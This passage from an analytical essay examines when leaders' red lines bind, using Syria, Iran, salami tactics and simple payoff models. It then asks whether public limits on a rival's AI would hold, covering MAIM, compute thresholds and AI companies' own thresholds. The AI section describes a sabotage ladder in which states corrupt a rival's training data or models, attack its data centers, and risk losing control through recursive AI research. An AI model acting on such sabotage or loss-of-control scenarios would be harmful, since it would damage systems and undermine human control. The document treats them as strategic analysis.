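*The American Conservative* has argued that Obama would never have come so close to war if he had not spoken carelessly in 2012. Its article *Obama and the Bogus 'Credibility' Argument* also quotes a later interview in which he complained that a president who departs from Washington's foreign policy "playbook" is "judged harshly", even when he has good reason to depart from it. *Obama and the Cult of 'Credibility'*, in *The Nation*, praises him for dismantling the credibility argument in the same interview.

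Obama's later view is weaker evidence than what he said while deciding. *Credibility and War Powers* (2014) notes that in September 2013 he seemed to embrace the argument that American credibility required a strike. But he was trying to win votes in Congress at the time and may have chosen the argument for that purpose.

His behavior is more informative. He had stayed out of a war that had already killed about 100,000 people, and he had let the small chemical attacks pass after drawing the line. Neither the deaths nor the line had been enough by itself to make him use force. After Ghouta, he faced a chemical massacre that he had publicly threatened to answer. In the first section's terms, the massacre raised S, the loss from letting the crossing stand, and his earlier words added A. Obama might have proposed a strike after Ghouta even without the line, because he cared about the ban on chemical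 weapons. But the line very likely made him readier to do so, and made it impossible for him to say nothing.

Obama's red line did not bind him to strike Syria, since a leader who was bound would not have given Congress a chance to stop him. We don't know whether he would have struck after a no vote, because Russia proposed putting Syria's chemical weapons under international control before Congress could vote.

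### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had therefore either hidden some of its sarin in 2013 or made more since. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had flown from. He had made no comparable threat, and had opposed a strike in 2013, so his strike provides little evidence about whether leaders feel bound by their own words.

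Afterward Trump's administration did draw a line, but its terms seemed unclear. On April 10 his spokesman, Sean Spicer, promised a response "if you gas a baby or drop a barrel bomb onto innocent people". Syria was using barrel bombs, which are crude explosives, so often that Spicer's words, taken literally, would have committed the United States to responding almost every day. AFP's *White House warns Syria on chemical, barrel bomb use* (2017) reports that a second official then said Spicer had meant only barrel bombs laced with chlorine.

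Syria crossed even the narrower line. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the treaty, later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. About a dozen people fell ill, and the United States did not strike. Two months later, a chlorine attack on Douma, another suburb of Damascus, killed more than 40 people. The United States, Britain and France then bombed three sites connected with the chemical weapons program. Under both presidents, small attacks drew no military response, and the United States struck or came close to striking only after a massacre.

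The first strike did not end chemical attacks, since the attacks on Saraqib and Douma came within a year. The effect of the second is harder to judge. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after April 2018, and in 2019–20 the government fought a large offensive in Idlib mainly with conventional weapons. The strikes may have deterred the government from using gas, but by then Assad was also winning and had much less need of it.

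*America's Samurai Myth*, by Jeremy Shapiro (2026) of the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Obama's decision not to strike Syria led to the destruction of most of its chemical arsenal, whereas Trump's strikes accomplished nothing. Shapiro rejects the familiar story that Obama wrecked American credibility and Trump restored it. Others had made similar arguments on the tenth anniversary of Ghouta. In *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later*, for example, DePetris (2023) thought a strike in 2013 would have changed little.

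Shapiro's comparison is right about the weapons. No plausible air strike would have destroyed 1,300 tons of chemicals, and bombing the stores might have released some of them. But "nothing" understates what the strikes achieved, since few chemical attacks followed the second strike. The deal also probably depended on Assad's fear that Obama would attack, so Obama's restraint doesn't fully explain it. The case supports making a threat and being willing to drop it in exchange for concessions, rather than never threatening or always striking.

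### The red line in the argument over Iran

On January 2, 2026, as protests spread across Iran, Trump wrote on social media that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them. A week later, when at least 42 people were confirmed dead, Ghasseminejad and Ben Taleblu (2026) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Iran was calling his bluff. The death toll soon reached the thousands.

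Commentators on Iran cited Obama's handling of Syria as a warning. Gerecht and Takeyh (2026) put their advice in the title, *Don't Repeat Obama's Mistake in Iran*, though the article's summary dated Obama's red line to 2013 instead of 2012. Ahmad Sharawi of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, gave nearly the same advice a day later. The Washington Examiner argued in *Trump should honor his Iran promise with action* (2026) that unenforced red lines are worse than none because they invite violence. It called for limited strikes on the forces behind the crackdown, considering sanctions or a cyberattack alone too weak, but opposed a full war.

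Most of these writers had favored a hard line on Iran for years, so their advice does not show that Trump's words had changed what they wanted. Hammer (2026), however, wrote that he would not have advised the threat, but that now that Trump had made it, Trump "must live up to his word". The theory attributes this kind of reasoning to domestic audiences, though Hammer worried more about America's credibility abroad than about its president's honesty.

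Trump had smaller responses available, as Obama did. By mid-January he had announced a 25% tariff on countries that broke the sanctions on Iran and said he had canceled meetings with Iranian officials, according to Tikvah's *The U.S. Has Drawn a Red Line in Iran* (2026). A large fleet gathered off Iran's coast while his envoys prepared for talks in Istanbul, where they planned to raise Iran's nuclear program, its missiles and its support for armed groups. Fox News' *Trump’s Iran Threats Face ‘Obama Red Line’ Test* reported that critics of Obama's decision on Syria thought it had emboldened America's enemies, while supporters thought it had avoided a wider war and removed much of Syria's chemical arsenal.

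The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28. The articles show what commentators urged Trump to do, but not what persuaded him, and he had reasons for confronting Iran that predated the protests. Shapiro objects to the advice itself, which he likens to a myth that a samurai's sword, once drawn, must taste blood. Obama threatened Assad with force but did not use it, and Assad still handed over most of his chemical weapons.

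## When the forbidden thing is a quantity that rises gradually

Kennedy's 1962 warning forbade something the Soviet Union either did or did not do. Obama's warning to Syria set a loose limit on quantity, and the United States did not strike after the small chemical attacks of early 2013. A leader can also forbid a rival to exceed a stated amount, such as a certain stock of enriched uranium. If the amount rises slowly, the rival's actions may never look plainly different from one day to the next.

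### What the public has to know

Citizens punish a leader for ignoring a crossed red line only if they believe that the leader ruled something out and that the rival has since done it, and only if they mind. An audience cost therefore depends on four conditions: the line is clear, the crossing is visible, someone with standing announces it, and the public cares.

Survey experiments meet the first three conditions by design, but voters watching a real rival's slow progress have to find out some other way that it has crossed the red line.

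People may not see why a numerical limit matters, even if the limit itself seems clear. Schelling (1980) considers why armies did not use poison gas in the Second World War, although they had no full formal agreement about it. "No gas" was a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. He concludes that unspoken limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He was writing about enemies who have to guess each other's rules, but voters have a similar problem. Almost anyone can tell whether an army has used gas, but it is harder to see much difference between 95 units of something and 105.

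Gradual growth also makes a crossing harder to see, because outsiders usually have to estimate the quantity. Suppose the limit is 100 and intelligence agencies can measure to within 20 either way. If the rival jumps from 80 to 150, even the lowest plausible figure is 130. If the rival instead adds 5 a month, four months pass between the real crossing and the point when nobody can reasonably deny it. During those months the leader can truthfully say that the evidence is unclear. Afterward, the total is only 5 higher than it was the month before, so newspapers have little to report.

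Someone then has to tell the public. In a 2006 article on politicians and the media, Slantchev asked how citizens could learn that a leader's policy was bad. In his model, they may hear from the government and the opposition, who have political reasons to mislead them, or from the press, which may get things wrong. He found that politicians' statements alone could not create audience costs in a democracy, but a press protected from political manipulation could.

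The press may not be independent enough to report that a red line has been crossed. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, review research showing that journalists rely heavily on officials for foreign news and often repeat the government's account of it. A leader caught bluffing has no reason to tell them. Journalists have more influence when leaders disagree about a matter that is open to interpretation, which might include a measurement if at least one politician disputes it.

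Potter and Baum (2014), in *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, argue that audience costs require both an opposition that exposes failures and media that carry its complaints to the public. Their test, which they summarized in a 2014 post on a London School of Economics blog, covered military disputes from 1965 to 1999. They measured opposition by the number of parties in parliament and media access by televisions per 1,000 people. Targets of countries with many parties were less likely to respond militarily when those countries had more televisions per person, but televisions made no difference for countries with few parties.

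This supports the idea that voters need both, though it relies on military responses to measure whether a threat failed, the same crude measure that weakened earlier studies of democracies. Counting parties is also a rough measure of opposition. The United States has only two large parties, yet one senator, Kenneth Keating, caused Kennedy a great deal of trouble over Cuba.

When the forbidden quantity rises slowly, an opposition senator has a harder time showing that it has crossed the red line. The government usually holds the best estimates and keeps them secret. A senator who announces a crossing early may be wrong, but by the time it is certain, it is no longer news.

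Potter and Baum note that the public knows and cares relatively little about foreign policy, so many voters would miss the announcement anyway. Prior (2014), in *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment*, notes that not every citizen has to follow the news for coverage to hold leaders to account. But those who do follow it must think the crossing matters, and 105 may not alarm them if the rival passed 90 and then 95 without visible harm.

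### Enforce, retreat or redefine

A simple inequality shows how these conditions could affect a leader's decision. It is an illustration and does not come from a published model. Let b be what the leader gains by enforcing the line, k the cost of enforcing it, and a the audience cost. Let p be the chance that the public sees an ignored crossing for what it is. The leader enforces when

b + p × a > k

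This is the first section's condition, C < S + A, with the audience cost reduced to allow for the chance that nobody notices. The first three conditions for punishment determine p, and the fourth determines a.

Suppose b = 4, a = 8 and k = 10. If the rival makes a sudden jump and p is 0.9, the left side is 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, so the leader enforces. If the quantity rises gradually past the limit amid disagreement and p is 0.3, the left side is 4 + 2.4 = 6.4, so the leader would rather redefine the line. The stakes and potential anger are the same in both cases. With these numbers, the leader enforces only if p is above 0.75.

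The table shows the leader's result from each choice, counting an unpunished crossing as zero.

| How the rival crosses the line | Enforcement | Open retreat | Redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | −6 | −8 | −7.2 |
| Disputed creep | −6 | −8 | −2.4 |

Open retreat is the worst choice in both rows because the leader admits the crossing and suffers the whole audience cost. If a good excuse, such as new intelligence, halved that cost, the loss from retreating would be 4, which is better than enforcing but still worse than redefining the line during a disputed creep.

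The chance p can fall a long way without any one condition failing completely. If the line is 97% likely to be clear, the crossing 97% likely to be visible, and an announcement 97% likely to reach voters, then p is about 0.91, assuming the three are independent. If each is two-thirds likely, p is about 0.3. Moderate doubt at each stage is therefore enough to make p low, even if the leader doesn't hide the crossing or silence the opposition.

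Redefining the line can also stop the audience cost from building up. In the earlier lock-in example, the penalty grew by 2 per unit of escalation, and the leader locked in when it reached 6, at t = 3. If this leader redefines the line at t = 2, when the penalty for backing down is 4, and the public accepts the new version, the penalty drops to zero and starts growing again. If the leader resets the line this way every two units, the penalty never exceeds 4, instead of reaching 20 by t = 10, and the leader never locks in.

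Slow growth gives a leader time to change the limit before anyone can prove that the rival has crossed it. When the rival is at 95 and rising, the leader can raise the limit to 150 or explain that it applies only to some of what the rival has. If the rival instead announces a finished weapon, the leader has to respond to that weapon.

### Salami tactics

A rival can advance in small steps. People call this salami tactics, from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi's claim that he had got his opponents to cut off parts of their own party "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the practice as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to reverse it.

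Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, joked that a child must have invented salami tactics, the method of getting past a limit in small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, which puts no more of the child in the water than before. The child next wades, at first no deeper, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight.

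He starts from the fact that every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate. No state goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border. A challenger can therefore try something small and call it an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, the challenger continues, and the small trespass becomes a precedent. Where there is a "continuous gradation of activity" instead of a sharp division between minor and major offenses, the challenger can keep increasing the trespass without ever making a challenge dramatic enough to call for a response.

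The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest in which one side tries to take what it wants and the other sets red lines to stop it. Fearon, by contrast, describes each side as trying to convince the other that it will fight. In Altman's account, a challenger may fully believe a threat and still look for a way around it.

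According to Altman, a red line can invite this by being arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. A limit on a quantity can be precise and still have the other three weaknesses. There may be no good reason to set it at 100 instead of 110, the rival may be able to reach the same goal without using more of the forbidden thing, and outsiders may be unable to measure the total.

Altman's evidence comes from case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis and from data on territory. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. According to *Salami Tactics*, he also found that states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine,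 reports that countries before 1945 started wars and then occupied large territories, but since then they have seized small regions and tried to avoid war.

These findings are good evidence that states often get around threats instead of confronting them, but weaker evidence about gradual growth. States may quarrel mostly over unclear borders, in which case many land grabs would involve gray areas even if gray areas were no easier to take. Repeated seizures from the same victim have been uncommon in peacetime since 1918, though Germany made them in the 1930s and several countries have made them in the Spratly Islands. A rival whose total rises every month may not be using salami tactics, because it may be growing for its own reasons and would grow at the same pace if nobody had drawn a line.

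Schelling also stressed that salami tactics can fail. He thought the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realizing that the United States would tolerate only so much. If the threshold is unclear, the challenger cannot be sure where it is either. A government that cannot respond to every small violation may therefore benefit from a reputation for occasionally responding when it does not have to. Suppose the rival gains 2 from each slice and loses 30 if the government responds. Taken on its own, a slice is a bad bet for the rival if the chance of a response is above 1 in 15.

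### Whether any single step is worth a fight

Letting each small crossing pass can do more harm than enforcing the red line at the start, even if, as the usual argument goes, no single step is worth a war. Suppose the rival will take ten steps, each doing 2 units of harm to the leader's country, and that enforcement would do 10 units of harm but stop all further steps. Each step does less harm than enforcement, but the ten together do 20 units, so acting at the start would leave the country 10 units better off.

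The country loses only 2 with each step the leader waits, so the leader can easily put off enforcement for too long. After five steps the country has lost 10 and stands to lose another 10, so enforcement no longer saves anything. From then on it is sensible to do nothing, even though it was a mistake to do nothing from the beginning.

Elections can make this worse. If each leader is in office for four steps and cares only about that period, preventing those steps saves 8, which is less than the 10 that enforcement costs, so no leader acts and the country loses the full 20. An audience cost could help. With b = 8, a = 8 and k = 10, the leader enforces if p is above 0.25, so even the disputed creep, with p = 0.3, would be just visible enough to make the leader enforce. The earlier example used b = 4, which is what a leader who looks only two steps ahead would save.

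Delay is rational if it gives the leader a good enough chance of avoiding the fight. Suppose talks might persuade the rival to stop after the next step, and the leader can still enforce the line if they fail. If enforcement means a loss of 10 whether it happens now or later, and waiting means a loss of 2, then waiting is worthwhile when the talks have more than a 20% chance of success. A leader may also gain by waiting for better intelligence or for allies who would share the burden.

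Delay also makes sense if the rival may not want all ten steps. In the *Salami Tactics* model, a defender should accept a fait accompli when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it could expect to save. In this example, enforcement at the first step is worthwhile only if the leader thinks the rival is more than 44% likely to take the other nine. By the fourth step, the leader has seen more evidence of the rival's plans but has less left to save, and would need to be more than 67% sure that the rival will take the rest. This gives a rival a strong reason to insist that its aims are limited. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination.

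Delay is more dangerous when the rival grows stronger with each step. The last column of the table assumes that every step adds 3 to the cost of enforcement.

| Steps already taken | Loss still to come | Cost of enforcement, constant | Cost of enforcement, rival growing stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

Waiting for talks now makes sense only if they are more than 38% likely to succeed, because failure would leave the leader facing a stronger opponent. This is the basic case for preventive action. But the opponent's growth also makes enforcement unwise after two steps instead of five, so a leader who misses the early steps has more reason than before to redefine the line.

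### When a number holds

A published number can be harder to evade than a vague phrase. "Serious escalation" can mean almost anything, but if a leader has said "no more than 100" and inspectors report 130, journalists need no special knowledge to see that the limit has been passed. Round figures are also easy to remember. A well-known number therefore raises p in the inequality, as long as someone can measure the quantity.

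Schelling's argument suggests that even an arbitrary limit may hold if everyone expects the first concession to lead to collapse. He compared this to giving up drinking. "Just one little drink" is an unstable compromise, and knowing this helps people abstain completely. Negotiators likewise defend a line by asking, "If not here, where?" A number that a leader has announced may gain some of this force because nobody has proposed another, but it would quickly lose that force once the leader accepted a slightly higher one.

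A numerical limit is easier to defend if it marks a difference in kind. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top. The line marked the point at which Iran would have nearly enough medium-enriched uranium to make a first weapon after further enrichment. Hymans and Gratias compare this position with Obama's looser line of "no Iranian nuclear weapon" and say that Netanyahu in effect treated enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as equivalent to a bomb. That equivalence is debatable, but voters can understand "enough for a bomb" as a reason for a limit.

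For some time afterward, Iran kept its stock of this uranium below Netanyahu's limit, partly by converting some of it for reactor fuel. Nobody outside the Iranian government can be sure that his speech was the reason. Iran also installed more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which would have let it make up the difference faster. The limit may have restrained Iran's stockpile while Iran expanded its capacity to enrich, as Altman would expect of an incomplete red line. Lebovic (2016) similarly argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that American and allied officials relied too much on tangible indicators and paid too little attention to a country's goals.

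Leaders may have honest reasons to move a numerical red line, such as learning that it no longer reflects the danger. Gould-Davies, writing about Russia in the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat*, observes that what states say they would not accept, and even what they believe they would not accept, can change radically and quickly. But the public cannot easily tell an honest correction from an evasion, and the leader's opponents have a strong incentive to call it an evasion.

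The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that the governments confronting Iran badly damaged their credibility by constantly shifting their red lines. Schelling described a similar problem after East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The United States did not use force, and American officials argued afterward that the wall had not violated any essential American right. He thought their statements were not fully persuasive because some people had expected more. He added that a commitment leaders could undo just by declaring it void would have been worthless in the first place.

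The earlier leader who reset the line every two units avoided lock-in only because the public forgot the whole penalty each time. Suppose instead that opponents keep quoting the old limit, so each reset removes only half the penalty. The penalty reaches 4 at t = 2, falls to 2, and rises to 6 by t = 4, when the leader locks in, just one unit later than without the reset. With these numbers, a leader can avoid lock-in indefinitely by redefining the line only if each reset removes at least two-thirds of the penalty.

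## Whether a public limit on a rival's AI would bind

The most detailed plan for using threats to stop a rival's AI is MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens their survival, whether or not a leader has promised to, and they think a rival who understands this will hold back. They do not propose a limit on training compute or test scores.

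### What MAIM would punish

The limit would forbid any one state from trying to dominate the others through AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development for the next generation of AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Other states would have reason to fear that the state running the recursion might gain weapons nobody could resist, or might lose control of the AI.

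The threatened responses escalate in stages. Governments first spy on the project to learn what to target. Then hackers or coerced employees tamper with the training data or the model, so that it turns out worse than its developers expected. The next stages are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary because the quieter methods are fairly easy. Putting a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

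In the first section's terms, this plan relies on S, the loss from letting a crossing stand, and very little on A, the audience cost. Fearon also contributed an essay to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), cites Fearon as arguing that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion. S would then be smaller than MAIM assumes, and a leader's public promise could more easily change the decision.

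### The dispute over where the line is

Hendrycks and his co-authors did not define their red line precisely, and most of their critics began with that omission. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line itself. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the threatening state must be able to explain it clearly.

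MIRI thinks a line at recursion does badly on all three. AI's help to researchers will grow smoothly, so no particular day will stand out as the crossing. A model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research, which makes it hard to forbid one and allow the other. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training, so one safely below the line may later cross it.

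MIRI also says the plan is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government can see missiles coming and knows who launched them, but a country moves toward superintelligence gradually, without any event as unmistakable as a launch. Countries also regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data center as an outrage. A leader who wanted to enforce a red line would have to change that view first.

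Delaney goes further in a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and says that there is "no discrete threshold" for superintelligence and that the gap between two countries' abilities matters instead. If so, any fixed limit is doubtful in principle, because the same Chinese model would alarm the United States if American models were far behind it and hardly matter if they were ahead. A red line based on the gap itself would move whenever either country released a new model.

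Outsiders may also be watching the wrong things. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that MAIM relies heavily on monitoring chips, computing power and data centers, although new algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors used, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Arnold worries that the United States might attack because China was stockpiling chips that it wanted for a national cloud service, or might miss a new design that mattered far more than chips.

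Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that recursion is a usable line. They say that if a huge fleet of AIs were designing its own successors without human help, other states would clearly be justified in disrupting it, and that most projections give those states months or years to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early act of sabotage can make a limit clear if talks fail to.

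They are right that a vague threat can deter. But a national blackout is sudden and obvious, so their example is vague only about how bad the damage must be to trigger a response. Like other vague threats, a MAIM threat would create almost no audience cost, even if it frightened the rival.

Delaney has roughly estimated the chance that MAIM would work if China were threatening the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The product of these estimates is about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and none depends on a leader having made a public promise.

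MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Satellites can photograph a construction site, so the public would be more likely to recognize a crossing. But one new data center does little harm by itself, so the leader would gain less by stopping it. In the previous section's inequality, b + p × a > k, the early line raises p and lowers b. In an invented example where a is 8 and k is 10, the left side comes to 8.4 for the early line (b = 2, p = 0.8) and 8.6 for the line at recursion (b = 7, p = 0.2). Both are below 10, so the leader would enforce neither line.

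### What governments have said so far

As of early December 2026, no government seems to have publicly threatened a rival over reaching a stated level of AI progress. Analysts discuss such threats more than officials do. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Wilkins (2026) covered this under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which is more alarming than the wording of the paper's summary supports.

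The two governments have mostly talked about other dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said planned talks with China would be about keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, Semafor reported in May 2026. An outside analyst suggests red lines for those talks in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. President Xi has warned that AI could escape human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but he called for shared global rules and did not name a limit for the United States. In March, China's Foreign Ministry complained about how the United States might use AI, responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to probe Chinese power grids (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

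The closest thing to a declared line came in a dispute over copying. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, soon accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained its model on the outputs of an American one, Claude Fable 5. According to Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026), Bessent then warned that when Chinese firms' distillation attacks "cross the line into IP theft", sanctions would be "on the table", as would the Entity List, a Commerce Department list that restricts foreign companies' access to American technology. His warning has the form of a red line, but it forbids one way of making progress and would still let a Chinese company reach any level of AI capability through its own research.

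China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against anything that caused substantive harm to Chinese interests. In the translated statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

The United States responded slowly and in stages. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that week that an administration official had described discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List as only preliminary. On September 8, three American security agencies issued an advisory that accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale" distillation and told American companies how to defend themselves. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory in *Ministry of Commerce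 spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*. By late November, new American chip restrictions were threatening Chinese developers' work, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected to need 12 months or more between major models, instead of its usual six, if it lost all its overseas computing.

Bessent kept his options open by saying only that sanctions would be on the table. A government can consider sanctions indefinitely, so nobody can show that he broke his word. The episode is therefore poor evidence about lock-in, but it does show how an American official words a threat about AI when nothing forces him to be specific.

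### How a limit on compute ages

Training compute is the obvious quantity for a numerical limit, and 10^26 operations is probably the best-known figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that size until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Suppose a president forbids a rival from training any model with more than 10^26 operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the rival could match a 10^26-operation model with 1/36 as many operations, about 2.8 × 10^24, and stay far below the limit.

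| Years since the president drew the line | Operations needed to match the original forbidden model | What 10^26 operations would buy, in first-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

A president who leaves the number alone therefore relaxes the limit sixfold every year without announcing a change. To keep the limit equally strict, the president would have to lower the number to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The rival could reasonably call that a new demand, and it might already have trained several models above the new figure while obeying the old one. The sixfold rate is an estimate, but a slower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would loosen by the same amount in a little over three years.

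This problem already exists. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A limit of 10^26 operations would have missed some of the world's most advanced models, yet outside analysts relying on those estimates might have accused Anthropic of breaking it. An intelligence agency might make better estimates, but voters would mostly hear the public ones.

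Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on all the chips a country owns might restrain a rival better than a limit on individual training runs, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that produce more efficient methods. But it would also become less effective as each chip came to do more useful work.

### The thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

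AI companies have published thresholds of their own. A company that sets one promises to change its own behavior, usually by adding safeguards, and does not threaten anyone else. These thresholds are therefore only partial evidence about red lines, but they show how companies act when a capability rises gradually toward a limit they have announced.

AI companies sometimes act before they are sure a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons with ChatGPT agent that July.

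Companies also loosen their commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Both companies revised their rules openly rather than quietly reinterpreting them.

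The closest match to MAIM's recursion line is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a November 2026 amendment to its S-1, a filing that American companies make before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

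So no single event marked the crossing, and Anthropic had to judge for itself when to declare it. Five days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. In another review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

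Conditions for recognizing a crossing were favorable here because the company had written the threshold, could examine its own work and was willing to say that it had met the threshold. Even so, outsiders could not check most of the evidence. A government watching a secretive rival would know much less, and the rival would have strong reason to deny a crossing.

The wording of Anthropic's threshold would also be dangerous in a threat against another country. The threshold covers expected acceleration, which sensibly lets a company add safeguards before harm occurs. But a leader who used the same wording against a rival could declare the limit crossed at almost any time, and the rival could never be sure how to obey.

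### An American president's red line

An American president might forbid China to build AI above a certain level of ability, such as being able to run a major cyberattack without human help. Americans could check compliance with this limit better than with a limit on compute. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI, and they generally release their models for anyone to download. Researchers can test a released model to show what it does, but not what its developer has kept back.

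It is less clear who would tell the public that a rival had crossed the limit. Remler found that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out. He recommends publishing them within 72 hours. A president who wanted to overlook a violation would presumably welcome the delay.

American AI companies might make the announcement instead. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its models to Moonshot, according to Reuters. But a company has a commercial interest in accusing its competitor. Moonshot said Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, and few voters could judge that dispute.

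Polls give only indirect evidence about how the public would react if a president ignored a red line. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development. Delaney thinks dominating other countries through AI is not a key priority for the American public. The reaction would probably depend on whether people had seen any harm.

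A president could also choose a milder response, such as adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List, which could cut it off from American chips, software and cloud services. Yet the government has been slow to use even this measure. In June 2026, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that officials were holding back while they weighed the risks to trade, and that listings approved by a government committee remained unpublished. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions to the list since October 2025.

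A president who wants good trade relations with China may therefore find even the mild response too damaging. Suppose that listing a company would do the president 5 units of harm and 2 units of good, and that ignoring a fully recognized crossing would bring an audience cost of 8. The president would then list the company only if the public were more than 37.5% likely to recognize the crossing, and a disputed test result might not make recognition that likely.

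### A Chinese leader's red line

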